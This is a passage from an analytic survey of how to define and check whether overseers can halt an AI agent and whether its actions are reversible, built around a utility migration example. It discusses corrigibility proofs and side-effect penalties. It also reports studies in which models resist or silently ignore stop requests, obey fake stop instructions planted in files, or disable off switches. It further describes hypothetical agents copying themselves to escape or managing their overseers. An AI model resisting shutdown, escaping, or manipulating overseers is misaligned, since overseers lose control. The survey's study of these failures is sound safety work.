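A program can find these states by starting from the halted ones and working backward. Let W₀ be the set of acceptable halted states. Each round then enlarges the set:

Wₖ₊₁ = Wₖ plus every state where some act of the overseers leads into Wₖ, whatever the response

Wₖ contains the states from which the overseers can force a halt in at most k moves. The computation is complete when a round adds no new states, which eventually happens in any finite model. Five states of the migration illustrate the computation.

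| State | The overseers' best act | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Halted | None needed | Halted |
| Connected: the engineer is at home and the credential works | Send the stop command | Halted |
| Locked out: the engineer is at home and the credential fails | Drive to the data centre | On site, or Escaped if the agent copies itself elsewhere during the drive |
| On site: the engineer is at the data centre | Cut the power | Halted |
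| Escaped: a copy runs on a server outside the utility's reach | None | Escaped |

W₀ contains only Halted. The first round adds Connected and On site, because one act leads from each of them to Halted. If the agent cannot copy itself during the forty-minute drive, the second round adds Locked out. If it can copy itself, one possible response leads to Escaped, so Locked out is not added and the computation ends after the first round. Escaped is not added in either case.

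In this calculation, the agent's resistance determines the list of possible responses, the deadline limits the number of moves, and the required end condition determines W₀. With a deadline of one move, Locked out fails even if the agent stays where it is.

The resulting set need not be an invariant of the plan. In Connected, the overseers can halt the agent if they act now. If they do nothing, the agent carries out step 3, and if the new credential is faulty, the state becomes Locked out. When the agent can escape, Locked out is outside the set, so a checker should reject step 3. The checker must therefore compute the set and then test every permitted step against it, as with any other candidate invariant.

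### A stop box with 1,000 codes

The backward computation assumes that the overseers know the state. Suppose instead that the only way to halt the agent is a stop box at the data centre, which takes a three-digit code and locks for the day after one wrong entry. Step 3 changed the code and nobody told the engineer. There are now 1,000 possible states, which differ only in the correct code. In each of them some entry would halt the agent, so the first round adds all 1,000 to the set. But the engineer doesn't know which code is correct, and so has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of halting the agent that day.

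The two claims differ in the order of their quantifiers. Each state has a code that works, but no single code works in all 1,000. The engineer needs one that does, because the states look the same.

If the box allowed unlimited attempts at five seconds each, the engineer could try every code in order and would succeed within about 83 minutes. This counts as an ability to halt, although it could not meet a one-minute deadline. It also requires the engineer to remember which codes have been tried. If the display shows the same blank prompt after each failure, an engineer who chose codes based only on the display would type the same one forever.

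Researchers express such distinctions in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), where the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that a team A has a strategy to enforce φ. A strategy is a conditional plan that specifies what to do in every possible situation. Under imperfect information it must be uniform, meaning it prescribes the same act in any two situations the player cannot tell apart. In *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information*, Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski (2016) read the imperfect-information formula as "A can identify and execute a strategy" that enforces the goal. Without the uniformity requirement, they say, the formula means only that A might succeed "if allowed to make lucky guesses along the way".

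A uniform strategy can still succeed by luck. "Type 417 whatever happens" is uniform, and it works if the code happens to be 417. On what Jamroga and colleagues call the objective reading, the engineer then has the ability to halt the agent. The subjective reading requires one strategy that succeeds from every state the team considers possible, so an engineer who does not know the code lacks the ability. A safety condition needs the subjective reading, because the team cannot rely on a halt that depends on a guess.

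#### What a program can decide

The difficulty of checking such formulas depends on what the overseers see and remember. If they see the whole state, Jamroga and colleagues report, checking takes time proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula. If they see only part of it and remember nothing, the problem is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Both results assume a model that lists every state. Real systems have much shorter descriptions, as programs or sets of variables, and the list of states can be exponentially longer than the description. Huang, Chen and Su claimed that for these compact descriptions the problem is complete for NEXP, a class that contains far harder problems than NP. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) re-examines that classification.

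No algorithm can decide in every case whether a team that sees only part of the state but remembers everything can keep a condition true for ever. Researchers had cited this result for years from unpublished work before Dima and Ţiplea (2011) proved it formally in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. They show how to turn any Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, into a finite game for three players. Two players form a team that must keep a condition called "ok" true for ever, although each observes only one fact about the state. The third player's choices make the game branch, and the branches side by side represent the cells of the machine's tape. A player who has seen the same history on two branches must act the same way on both, which carries information from one cell to the next. The team can succeed if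 and only if the machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts.

An invariant requires a condition to stay true forever, so this result is directly relevant to two overseers who see different screens. It does not apply to a single overseer with a perfect memory, because a program can track the set of states consistent with that person's observations and treat each such set as a single state of a larger game. The larger game is still finite, though n states can produce up to 2ⁿ sets. This method fails with two overseers, because the right action for each depends on what the other has seen. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, prove that the problem is decidable for certain classes of game, including those with hierarchical observation, in which the players can be ranked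 so that each sees everything the next one sees. The utility could arrange this by showing the engineer every alarm that reaches the site operator.

Jamroga and colleagues offer upper and lower bounds for cases in which an exact answer takes too much computation. The upper bound assumes that the overseers see the full state. If they cannot force a halt under that assumption, they cannot do so with less information. The lower bound starts with the set of states in which the overseer knows that the agent has halted. Each round adds a state only if a single action leads into the set from every state that looks the same to the overseer. For one overseer this check is sound, since it never attributes to the overseer an ability it lacks, though it misses some real ones. For a team the check can make both kinds of error, so they modify the one-step operator to restore soundness.

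### An off-switch predicate that is always true

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, puts a halting predicate inside the agent's objective. The proposal aims to make agents corrigible, which roughly means that they accept correction and shutdown. In a one-round game, the agent may act at once and bypass its off switch, wait for a human to reply ON or OFF, or switch itself off. Its preferences depend on five scores: deference to the human, access to the switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task. The weights are intended to give earlier scores priority over later ones.

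The score for switch access depends on this predicate:

ButtonFunctional(S) = 1 if f(S, w(a), OFF) ∈ S_sd, and 0 otherwise

Here S is the current state, w(a) means that the assistant waits before doing a, and f gives the next state. The predicate is therefore true if waiting and receiving the reply OFF leads into the "agent-off" region S_sd. In the version of July 2025, Nayebi defines that region as a set of outcomes:

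S_sd = { f(S, OFF, ∅), f(S, w(a), OFF) | S ∈ 𝒮 }

The second item in the braces is the outcome of the transition that the predicate is meant to test. If the stop channel is broken and the engineer replies OFF, the signal never reaches the agent, and it keeps running. The resulting state is still an outcome of waiting and being told to stop, so it belongs to the agent-off region by definition. The predicate therefore equals 1 in every state, and the score derived from it is always zero. The theorem that an optimal assistant never changes the probability of successful shutdown is then true whether or not the switch works.

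Nayebi corrects this in the version published in workshop proceedings in February 2026. Each state is now a pair of the environment and an ON or OFF mark for the agent, and S_sd is the set of states marked OFF. This definition does not refer to the transition, so the transition can fail the test. In the five-state example, the predicate is 1 in Connected and 0 in Locked out, where the engineer's reply changes nothing.

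The repaired predicate covers only one act and one move, so it does not account for the power switch forty minutes away. It also has a single mark for the agent. Nayebi's many-step game adds a list of sub-agents to the state and requires every agent the assistant starts to be corrigible too. That requirement would not cover a second copy that somebody else left running on an old server.

#### A penalty for mending the switch

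The score compares two beliefs. Let b∅ be the agent's prediction of the next state if it does nothing at this step, and b′ its prediction given what it actually does and how the human replies. With u as shorthand for the predicate, the score is

U₂ = −|E_b∅[u] − E_b′[u]|

Since u is either 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability that the switch works. An action that lowers this probability from 0.98 to 0.02 scores −0.96. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.98 also scores −0.96 because of the absolute value, so the agent is penalized as much for repairing a broken switch as for breaking a working one.

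This is partly deliberate. Nayebi writes that the score preserves access to shutdown and does not maximise it, so that the agent has no reason to accumulate options. But the 2015 definition of corrigibility by Soares and colleagues, which Carey and Everitt (2023) quote in *Human Control*, includes a tendency to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least to report that they are broken. Nayebi's paraphrase omits this tendency. If max(0, E_b∅[u] − E_b′[u]) replaced the absolute value, the score would penalise only losses of access. The agent could then repair the switch without a penalty, though it would still have no reason to do so.

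A score of zero means only that the agent's action does not change the probability, so an action can score zero even if the switch was broken from the start. An inductive invariant must hold initially and be preserved by each step. The score covers only preservation, so somebody else has to establish that the condition holds initially. The probability is also the agent's own. If the login service reports that it issued the engineer's new credential, the agent may go on assigning 0.98, with no penalty, even though the credential does not work.

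The repair creates a new gap in the theorem. Suppose the agent asks permission for step 3, the engineer grants it, and the step destroys the engineer's access. The agent waited as it should, but the probability that the switch works has fallen. The claim that U₂ is zero in every reachable history therefore also requires assuming that no approved action affects the switch. This problem did not appear with the original predicate because that predicate could never change.

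### Nayebi's guarantees over many steps

In the many-step game, play enters a permanent shutdown state whenever either party selects OFF. The rules thus guarantee that a stop command works once the human is able to give one. What remains uncertain is whether the agent asks first, tells the truth and avoids irreversible steps. For an agent with learned and slightly inaccurate scores, Nayebi bounds the probability that it ever fails in one of these ways over T steps:

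Pr(failure) ≤ ε × C × (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ^−(T−1))

Here ε measures the errors in learning and planning, and C is large when the safety margins between the weights are small. The discount factor γ is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now.

The theorem assumes that each margin exceeds 2Bγ ÷ (1 − γ), where B is at least the sum of the four safety weights. The smallest margin is no larger than the weight on low impact. The other three weights must all exceed that weight, and the first must be more than one and a half times as large as it, so B is more than four and a half times the smallest margin. Therefore γ must be below 0.1. (The July appendix gives a limit of up to one third. It requires the weights to stay in order, but does not calculate how much this lowers the limit. For larger values of γ, it suggests clipping the rewards.) With γ below 0.1, the sum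 in brackets exceeds 111,111 for a six-step plan. To keep the probability of failure in the migration under 1 per cent this way, ε × C would have to be less than about one in eleven million.

Nayebi also models a gradual loss of control with a meter L that runs from 0 to 1. If no failure occurs during a plan of T steps, the probability that the meter ever passes a level λ is at most exp(−λ² ÷ 2T). For six steps and a level close to 1, this bound is 92 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as plans get longer. Both calculations show that the proofs guarantee very little about plans of realistic length, not that such an agent would be dangerous.

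#### An undecidable question and a finite one

Nayebi then considers an agent that an attacker has modified, and proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof takes any computer program P and builds an agent that idles while it simulates P and misbehaves once P halts. A program that could judge every such agent would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. The difficulty comes from unlimited programs and unlimited time, whereas in Dima and Ţiplea's game it comes from two players with separate views of a finite world. Despite both results, a checker can still approve some plans and refuse those it cannot settle.

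Nayebi states that, with a limit of H steps, a randomized algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero. The proof in the July version uses a procedure that runs the agent many times, adds noise to protect privacy, and reports "safe" if the estimated rate of violations is below one quarter. An agent that commits a violation in one run out of ten would nearly always pass.

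The claim would fail even with more accurate estimates. An agent might assign "true" or "false" at random to the variables of a logical formula and misbehave only if the assignment satisfies the formula. Its probability of misbehaving is then zero exactly when the formula has no solution, so a fast test for zero would also be a fast test for whether a formula has a solution. That problem is NP-complete, and computer scientists widely believe that no fast test for it exists. The claim is unchanged in the workshop version.

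Sampling does support a weaker conclusion, about probability. If an agent misbehaves in at least 1 per cent of runs, the chance of seeing 300 independent clean runs is below 5 per cent. Seeing 300 clean runs is therefore useful evidence that the agent misbehaves less often than that, provided the simulated runs resemble the real ones.

### Noticing the need and daring to press

A perfect off switch doesn't help if nobody uses it. In an extreme example from Nayebi, letting the agent act is worth −2 and stopping it is worth −1. The agent always asks first, but the human always answers ON, so the result is always −2.

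Carey and Everitt combine the switch with the person who holds it. Their property, shutdown instructability, has three parts:

- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the system and all its sub-agents shut down with probability 1.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information available, continuing has a lower expected value than shutting down.
- Caution: shutting down has an expected value of at least zero, where zero is a neutral outcome.

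Vigilance, obedience and caution together guarantee that the agent's expected value to the human is not negative. When shutting down is better than continuing, a vigilant human requests it and an obedient agent complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The agent therefore does at least as well on average as one that always shuts down, and caution ensures that the expected value of always shutting down is not negative.

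Obedience depends on what would happen if somebody forced a request to stop to occur. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker form, in which the agent never actually ignores a request. A record with no refusals establishes only the weaker form, which an agent satisfies automatically if nobody has ever asked it to stop.

A human can be vigilant without knowing about a fault. An engineer who weighs the evidence correctly and lets step 6 proceed is vigilant by Carey and Everitt's definition even if the backup turns out to be corrupt, because their guarantee holds on average. An engineer who knows nothing can also be vigilant by requesting shutdown every time, and one with better information can make fewer requests and still be vigilant.

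The caution condition rules out an agent that obeys every request but avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable, so that a vigilant human has good reason not to ask. But caution is also an average. Suppose a halt would harm the utility by 4 units during step 4 and benefit it by 1 unit during any of the other five steps. If all six steps are equally likely, the average is about +0.17, so the plan passes even though nobody would dare to stop it during step 4. Carey and Everitt suggest treating each moment of a longer process as a separate shutdown problem, which would reveal the problem at step 4.

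Shutdown instructability is a joint property of an agent and a particular human, so a change of staff can destroy it without any change to the software. The agent can also influence the human. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that an agent with a benevolent goal may have no reason to harm people in general, yet may have a reason to manage the few who can overrule it. The overseers would then formally keep their veto but never be able to use it. If three people can stop the utility's agent and it serves 200,000 customers, a goal that weighs everyone's welfare equally gives those three a combined weight of 0.0015 per cent. Clark restricts the argument to agents that treat their goal as settled and see no value in correction; an agent that values correction has a reason to keep the veto effective. Clark acknowledges disagreement about how common agents that see no value in correction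 are.

### The definition meets the migration

A strict version of the sentence might read: "Using only actions known to work, the on-call engineer can within one minute stop every copy of the agent and every program it has started, whatever the agent does with its permissions, while leaving somebody in control of the pumps."

The phrase "every program it has started" matters as early as step 2. The agent might set up a job on the new servers that deletes the old database at midnight. If the engineer stops the agent at eleven but forgets the job, step 6 still happens. This would count as a successful halt under a definition that covers only the agent.

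If the agent cancels the old credential at step 3 before the engineer has tested the new one, the engineer has, at least briefly, no credential known to work. If the agent waits until the engineer has used the new credential to stop a test process, the engineer has a tested way to stop the agent throughout, as long as the test process and the agent respond to the same command.

At step 4, even a working stop command can be dangerous. Halfway through the switch, the old servers may have given up control of the pumps before the new ones have taken it, and stopping the agent then would leave the pumps without a controller. In the backward computation, W₀ now contains only the halted states in which the pumps have a controller, and no single command reaches one of those states from the middle of the switch. The strict condition therefore forbids step 4 in this form. The utility could make the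 old servers resume control automatically when commands cease, which would change what can happen when the agent is stopped. Or it could exempt the interval, as Thorstad's circumstances would allow, and accept that it has no safe way to halt the agent for those seconds.

After step 6 the old system no longer exists. If the new servers need the agent's constant attention, the engineer can still stop the agent within a minute and keep the pumps running by hand, but billing and leak detection may fail for days. The predicate remains true even though halting causes more disruption, and the disruption grows if staff gradually forget how to run the system themselves. The utility could add a limit on this disruption. That limit would be better as a separate condition, because engineers can test whether a command works, but managers, customers and regulators may disagree about how much disruption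 is acceptable.

### Do current models stop when asked?

Many stop mechanisms rely on the agent's cooperation, since the request arrives as text and the model chooses its reply. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models comply. They cut short records of agents at work, inserted a request to stop, and observed what the model did next. A signature check let the model confirm that the request came from a trusted operator.

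The researchers tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections: software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2) and recorded sessions between developers and coding agents (SWE-chat). They used six wordings of the request and ten insertion points for each task, which made 63,000 tests in total. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat.

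Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check, with 300 responses per model on each of the first two collections. In a further experiment, they hid false stop requests in files and query results that the agent read while working. The correct response to these requests was to carry on.

| Model | Did not stop, with signature check | Did not stop, without it | Obeyed a false request |
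|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When models had no way to verify requests, those that stopped most readily for real operators also tended to stop for impostors. Choosing the overseers is therefore a technical decision as well as a legal one. If write access to a file is enough to halt the agent, an attacker with that access could stop the migration halfway through step 4.

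Verification did not remove all resistance. On SWE-chat, about 61 per cent of the failures to comply came after the model had checked the signature and received confirmation. Some models said that they wanted to finish first. When Kimi K3 was told that it had used 95 per cent of its token budget and must terminate, it replied that it needed to apply the fix quickly before the budget ran out. In 77 per cent of the failures in the tests without verification, the agent silently kept working, so an overseer who watched only for explicit refusals would have missed these failures.

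Compliance also varied with when the request came. DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6 per cent for requests early in the record to 6.1 per cent for late ones, while Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent. Passing a stop test before step 1 is therefore weak evidence that a model will stop at step 5.

Thorstad reports much higher figures from an earlier experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026). They gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. An instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced Grok 4's rate to 2 per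 cent. Thorstad objects that the experiment used a single task in which continuing did no harm, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model. He also cites work at Google DeepMind in which clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in three leading models.

*ShutdownMod* answers part of this criticism by using varied tasks and verified requests, and it still found some resistance. But its tasks were also harmless to continue, and in the two benchmark collections the models' commands were never executed. Both experiments measure whether a model complies with a request, not whether overseers can force a halt. The agent's willingness to stop does not matter if the engineer can cut the power and the agent has no copy elsewhere. If the only way to stop the agent is to send it a message, no compliance rate below 100 per cent satisfies a definition that must hold however the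 agent responds.

### Legal wordings

Laws set some of the six parameters and leave others open. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk systems, calls for a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". It specifies the overseers (the people assigned to watch the system) and the end condition, which many technical definitions omit. A stop command that leaves the pumps without a controller would not satisfy this wording. The article also calls for overseers to be able to monitor for anomalies and stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much, which is close to Carey and Everitt's vigilance. It does not set a deadline, mention copies or sub-agents, or specify what resistance the procedure must overcome.

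In the UK, a group of MPs has backed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give the government powers to turn off dangerous AI systems. According to Computer Weekly, data centre operators would have to install the technical means to comply and hold regular emergency exercises. After an incident, they would have to take corrective measures and introduce monitoring before resuming. The exercises matter because they would provide evidence about whether a halt is actually possible, which an unused shutdown mechanism does not.

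The proposal also separates two meanings of "can": having the authority to order a halt and having the means to bring one about. Different people may hold these, such as a minister with the authority and a technician at the data centre with the means. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the House of Commons published on 18 November, lists the "power to stop" as one of ten gaps, and lists enforceable containment and stronger safeguards for irreversible release separately. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and an order to British data centres does not stop copies running abroad.

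## Irreversibility

A developer that publishes a model's weights can take down the download page an hour later, but it cannot recover the copies other people have made. Whether taking down the page reverses the release depends on how reversal is defined. The invariant "no irreversible harm so far" depends on the same definition, which must be precise enough for a checker to evaluate the invariant as true or false.

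### What counts as going back

A change from an earlier state s to the present state s′ is reversible for an actor if the actor can get from s′ to some state equivalent to s within stated limits on resources and time. Reversibility therefore depends on the actor, the standard of equivalence and the two limits, as well as on the two states.

Suppose the agent deletes the utility's old database at noon, the copy at the new data centre turns out to be corrupt, and a contractor holds a tape from the night before. The utility can reverse the deletion if it has two days and £5,000 to retrieve the tape. The agent can't reverse it, because it has no authority to order the tape. The tape lacks the morning's meter readings, so the restored database is equivalent to the old one for a manager who needs customers' addresses, but not for one who needs those readings.

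Without these settings, the word "irreversible" isn't useful. If "equivalent" means identical, every change is irreversible, because time has passed and the logs have grown. If "equivalent" only requires a file with the same name, hardly any deletion is irreversible, because anyone can create an empty file with that name. With no limit on cost or time, deleting the customer database would count as reversible, because the utility could write to all its customers and retype the data from their answers.

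Saying that an action "can" be reversed is ambiguous, as is saying that "overseers can still halt the system". *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two strengths of reversibility for actions with uncertain effects. An action is weakly reversible if some course of events leads back to the earlier state. It is strongly reversible if the actor has a policy that can end only in the earlier state and never loses the chance of reaching it. A deletion is weakly reversible at best if the only backup is on a tape that may be unreadable.

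Whether an agent can undo an action also depends on what it knows. Suppose it can send the command "close the valve" whether the valve is open or closed. The valve is closed afterwards in both cases. If it was open before, opening it restores the earlier state, and if it was already closed, doing nothing does. Each case can be reversed, but no single procedure works for both, just as no single code opened the stop box in all 1,000 states. Med and colleagues meet this obstacle in what they call uniform reversibility, which requires one policy for all the earlier states. When two histories lead to the same state, a policy based only on the current state cannot restore the right earlier state in both cases, so a record of the earlier state is needed.

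### Branching futures and single records

"The utility can always go back" is a claim about branching futures. Computation tree logic, a standard notation for such claims, expresses it as AG EF p. AG means "in every state the system can reach", and EF means "some continuation leads to a state where". Here p could be "the service is equivalent to what it was before the migration". Because EF requires only that some continuation exists, the formula expresses the weak kind of reversibility. A claim that the utility can bring about an outcome whatever happens requires a strategy, as did the claim that it can halt.

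A log records one path through this tree. Two versions of the migration could have identical logs for steps 1 to 5, even though the old servers could take back control of the pumps in one version but not in the other, because a licence expired at step 4. If nobody tries to switch back, the log doesn't show what would have happened, even if every entry is accurate. The same log is therefore consistent with the formula being true or false.

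Research on monitoring running programs has examined such properties. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (2023) gives the example "a system that can receive a message cannot also close". No single run provides enough evidence that a system has this property. A run that starts with a received message does not refute it either, because that would also require evidence that the system could have closed from the same state. The paper therefore combines several runs of the same system. For the utility, this would mean rehearsing the migration on a test system and turning back at different points. One successful return shows that a return was possible from the state where it began, which months of uneventful logs do not show. It gives no evidence about states that no rehearsal visited, so showing that a return is always possible still requires a model.

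### How hard the question is for a planner

Given a complete model, a program can decide whether an action is reversible by treating the earlier state as a goal and looking for a plan that reaches it. This is about as hard as planning itself. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) proves that deciding reversibility is PSPACE-complete for actions with deterministic effects. Deciding whether a plan exists for an ordinary goal is also PSPACE-complete. Problems in PSPACE can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the description, but the hardest of them are thought to need exponential time.

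Med and colleagues found that when effects are uncertain, weak reversibility remains PSPACE-complete, while strong reversibility is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. For strong reversibility when a single policy must work for all earlier states, they could show only that the complexity lies between EXPTIME and its non-deterministic counterpart, NEXPTIME.

Real tools are templates, such as "delete file f", that apply to any number of objects. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether such a template is reversible. The undecidability comes from allowing any sentence of first-order logic to describe the starting states, rather than from undoing itself. If the list of objects is fixed, the problem is decidable but EXPSPACE-complete, which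 means it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory.

The strictest version requires one fixed sequence of actions to undo the template from every state in which it applies. This version is easier, and is again PSPACE-complete. A template is reversible in this sense exactly when it touches only facts listed in its precondition and can be reversed by a sequence of actions that also touch only those facts. "Close the valve" qualifies if the command works only on an open valve, because the precondition then specifies what to restore. These are worst-case results, and a checker may find the inverse of a particular action immediately. They also assume a closed world, so a plan that restores every fact in the model may leave facts outside it changed.

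### Relative reachability

Work on AI safety began with a related problem: how to discourage an agent from causing damage that its designers forgot to mention. For this purpose Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured irreversibility by degree and subtracted the result from the agent's reward. They start from the reachability of one state from another:

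R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves

N is the number of steps from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. When γ is 1, R is simply the highest probability of ever reaching y. One could then penalise the agent by 1 − R(present state; earlier state). But this penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next hundred. Relative reachability instead compares the present state s with a baseline state z and averages the loss over all states x:

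d(s; z) = (1 ÷ number of states) × Σₓ max(R(z; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Take a model of the migration with four states, according to which sound copies of the database exist: both, only the old one, only the new one, or none. The agent can duplicate a sound copy or delete one, and γ is 1. All four states are reachable from each of the first three, but only "none" is reachable from "none". If the new copy is sound, deleting the old one leads from "both" to "only the new one", and d is 0. If the new copy is corrupt, the same command leads from "only the old one" to "none". Three of the four states are no longer reachable, so d is 0.75. An agent that doesn't know whether the backup is sound cannot tell which penalty applies. (With γ at 0.99 the harmless deletion also costs a little, about 0.005, because some states are now a step further away.)

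#### Three baselines

The result depends heavily on the choice of z. Krakovna and colleagues tested three choices in gridworlds, simple simulated floor plans made of squares.

The first baseline is the starting state. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who eats it. Once the sushi is eaten, the starting state can't be reached again, so relative reachability gave the agent a reason to take the sushi off the belt. A migration agent with this baseline would have a reason to block new meter readings, because each one takes the database further from its starting state.

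The second baseline, inaction, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. The agent is no longer penalized when the person eats the sushi, since that would have happened anyway. In another test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off the belt and break. With a discounted measure, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put it back, because the vase is broken in the baseline.

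*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the third baseline, stepwise inaction, which compares the latest action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized once for each change, when it makes it, and gains nothing by cancelling it later. Relative reachability originally used the inaction baseline, but the revised version of Krakovna and colleagues' paper adopts the stepwise one. With this baseline, relative reachability avoided the bad behaviour in the sushi and vase tests, and in a third test where the agent could push a box irreversibly into a corner. The simpler penalty, 1 − R, failed the box test with every baseline.

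Stepwise inaction assumes that doing nothing is neutral. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash at almost every moment. The agent is then not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, doing nothing halfway through the switch in step 4 of the migration leaves the pumps without a controller, so an agent would not be penalized for flooding that its inaction would also have caused. The exact measure also requires computing how reachable every state is from every other, which is infeasible for anything much larger than a gridworld.

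### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replace the question "which states can the agent still reach?" with "how well could the agent still pursue other goals?" The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward of kind i that the agent could expect in the long run if it took action a in state s and then did its best for that goal. With ∅ for doing nothing,

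Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximises its ordinary reward minus λ × Penalty ÷ Scale, where Scale is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅) and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

For example, suppose the auxiliary goals are answering billing queries and detecting leaks, and each is worth 10 if the agent waits. Deleting the only sound database reduces these values to 2 and 3, a total drop of 15. Dividing this penalty by the scale of 20 gives 0.75. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the agent loses about 0.50, so it deletes the database if finishing step 6 earns it 1.

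Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one auxiliary goal for reaching each state. Turner and colleagues were surprised by how little the choice of goals mattered in their gridworlds. When they assigned random rewards to states, five such reward functions were enough to avoid the side effects in a test with a crate. Their explanation is that damage tends to obstruct many goals at once, including the correct goal that nobody specified. However, these worlds had a few dozen squares, so a random goal had a fair chance of involving the crate.

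The absolute value bars in the formula mean that gains are penalised as much as losses. If only losses were penalised, an agent that foresaw its own shutdown could hide from its overseers without a penalty, because staying active improves its prospects for every auxiliary goal. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with an off switch, using the inaction baseline. Under both measures, agents disabled the switch when only losses were penalised and left it alone when any change was penalised. The drawback of penalising any change is that the agent is also penalised for improvements. Nayebi's proposal, whose low-impact score builds on attainable utility, has the same drawback.

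A one-step comparison can also miss effects that arrive later. Suppose the agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on. With γ at 0.996, disabling the switch at the first step is worth 250. Waiting is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the second step. The penalty is only 1, even though disabling the switch determines whether the agent stays on. The version of the method that learns without a model of its surroundings failed this test. The remedy is to simulate the agent doing nothing after each choice and compare the results.

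#### From penalty to invariant

Turner took up the method again in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the Q-values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models. It also adjusts λ automatically, raising it after each bad outcome and lowering it after each good one, so that the long-run share of bad outcomes stays near a chosen target. This guarantee is useful for frequent, minor failures, but much less useful when one bad outcome is the loss of the last copy of a database, because λ rises only after the loss.

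All these methods produce a penalty, whereas an invariant needs a limit. Krakovna and colleagues deliberately preferred a penalty, because an agent that must never make its starting state unreachable could not break eggs to make an omelette. A checker could turn the penalty into a limit by refusing any step that scores above some threshold. With the stepwise baseline, however, each comparison starts afresh, so the threshold is again a stage-wise limit rather than a mission-wide one. If it permits the loss of one irreplaceable file, a plan with a hundred steps may lose a hundred of them and still pass at every step.

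### Labels for the actions of AI agents

An agent that calls software tools uses commands such as "send" and "delete", and nobody can list the states of the world that these commands act on. The agent may also notice the danger too late. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differed in one detail, which made acting right in one and wrong in the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 per cent of pairs. In a typical failure, the model cancelled a customer's flight before discovering that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Several groups have therefore tried to label actions by reversibility before an agent uses them.

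#### Four classes and a change of mind

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes:

- Idempotent actions leave the world unchanged, such as reading a file.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse, such as creating a file.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action makes the result acceptable, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
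- Irreversible actions have no affordable remedy, such as deleting unique data without a backup.

("Idempotent" usually means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a database is idempotent in that sense, so the label invites mistakes.)

They used the classes to handle users who change their minds while an agent is at work, for instance by switching from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue. Their algorithm finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, undoes or compensates for the work from that point on, and plans again. In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, a language model scored the results from 1 to 5. The algorithm averaged 3.07 and discarded 0.78 completed steps per run. Undoing everything and starting again averaged 3.17, a difference that could be due to chance, and discarded 11.41 steps. Ignoring the new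 request scored 1.99.

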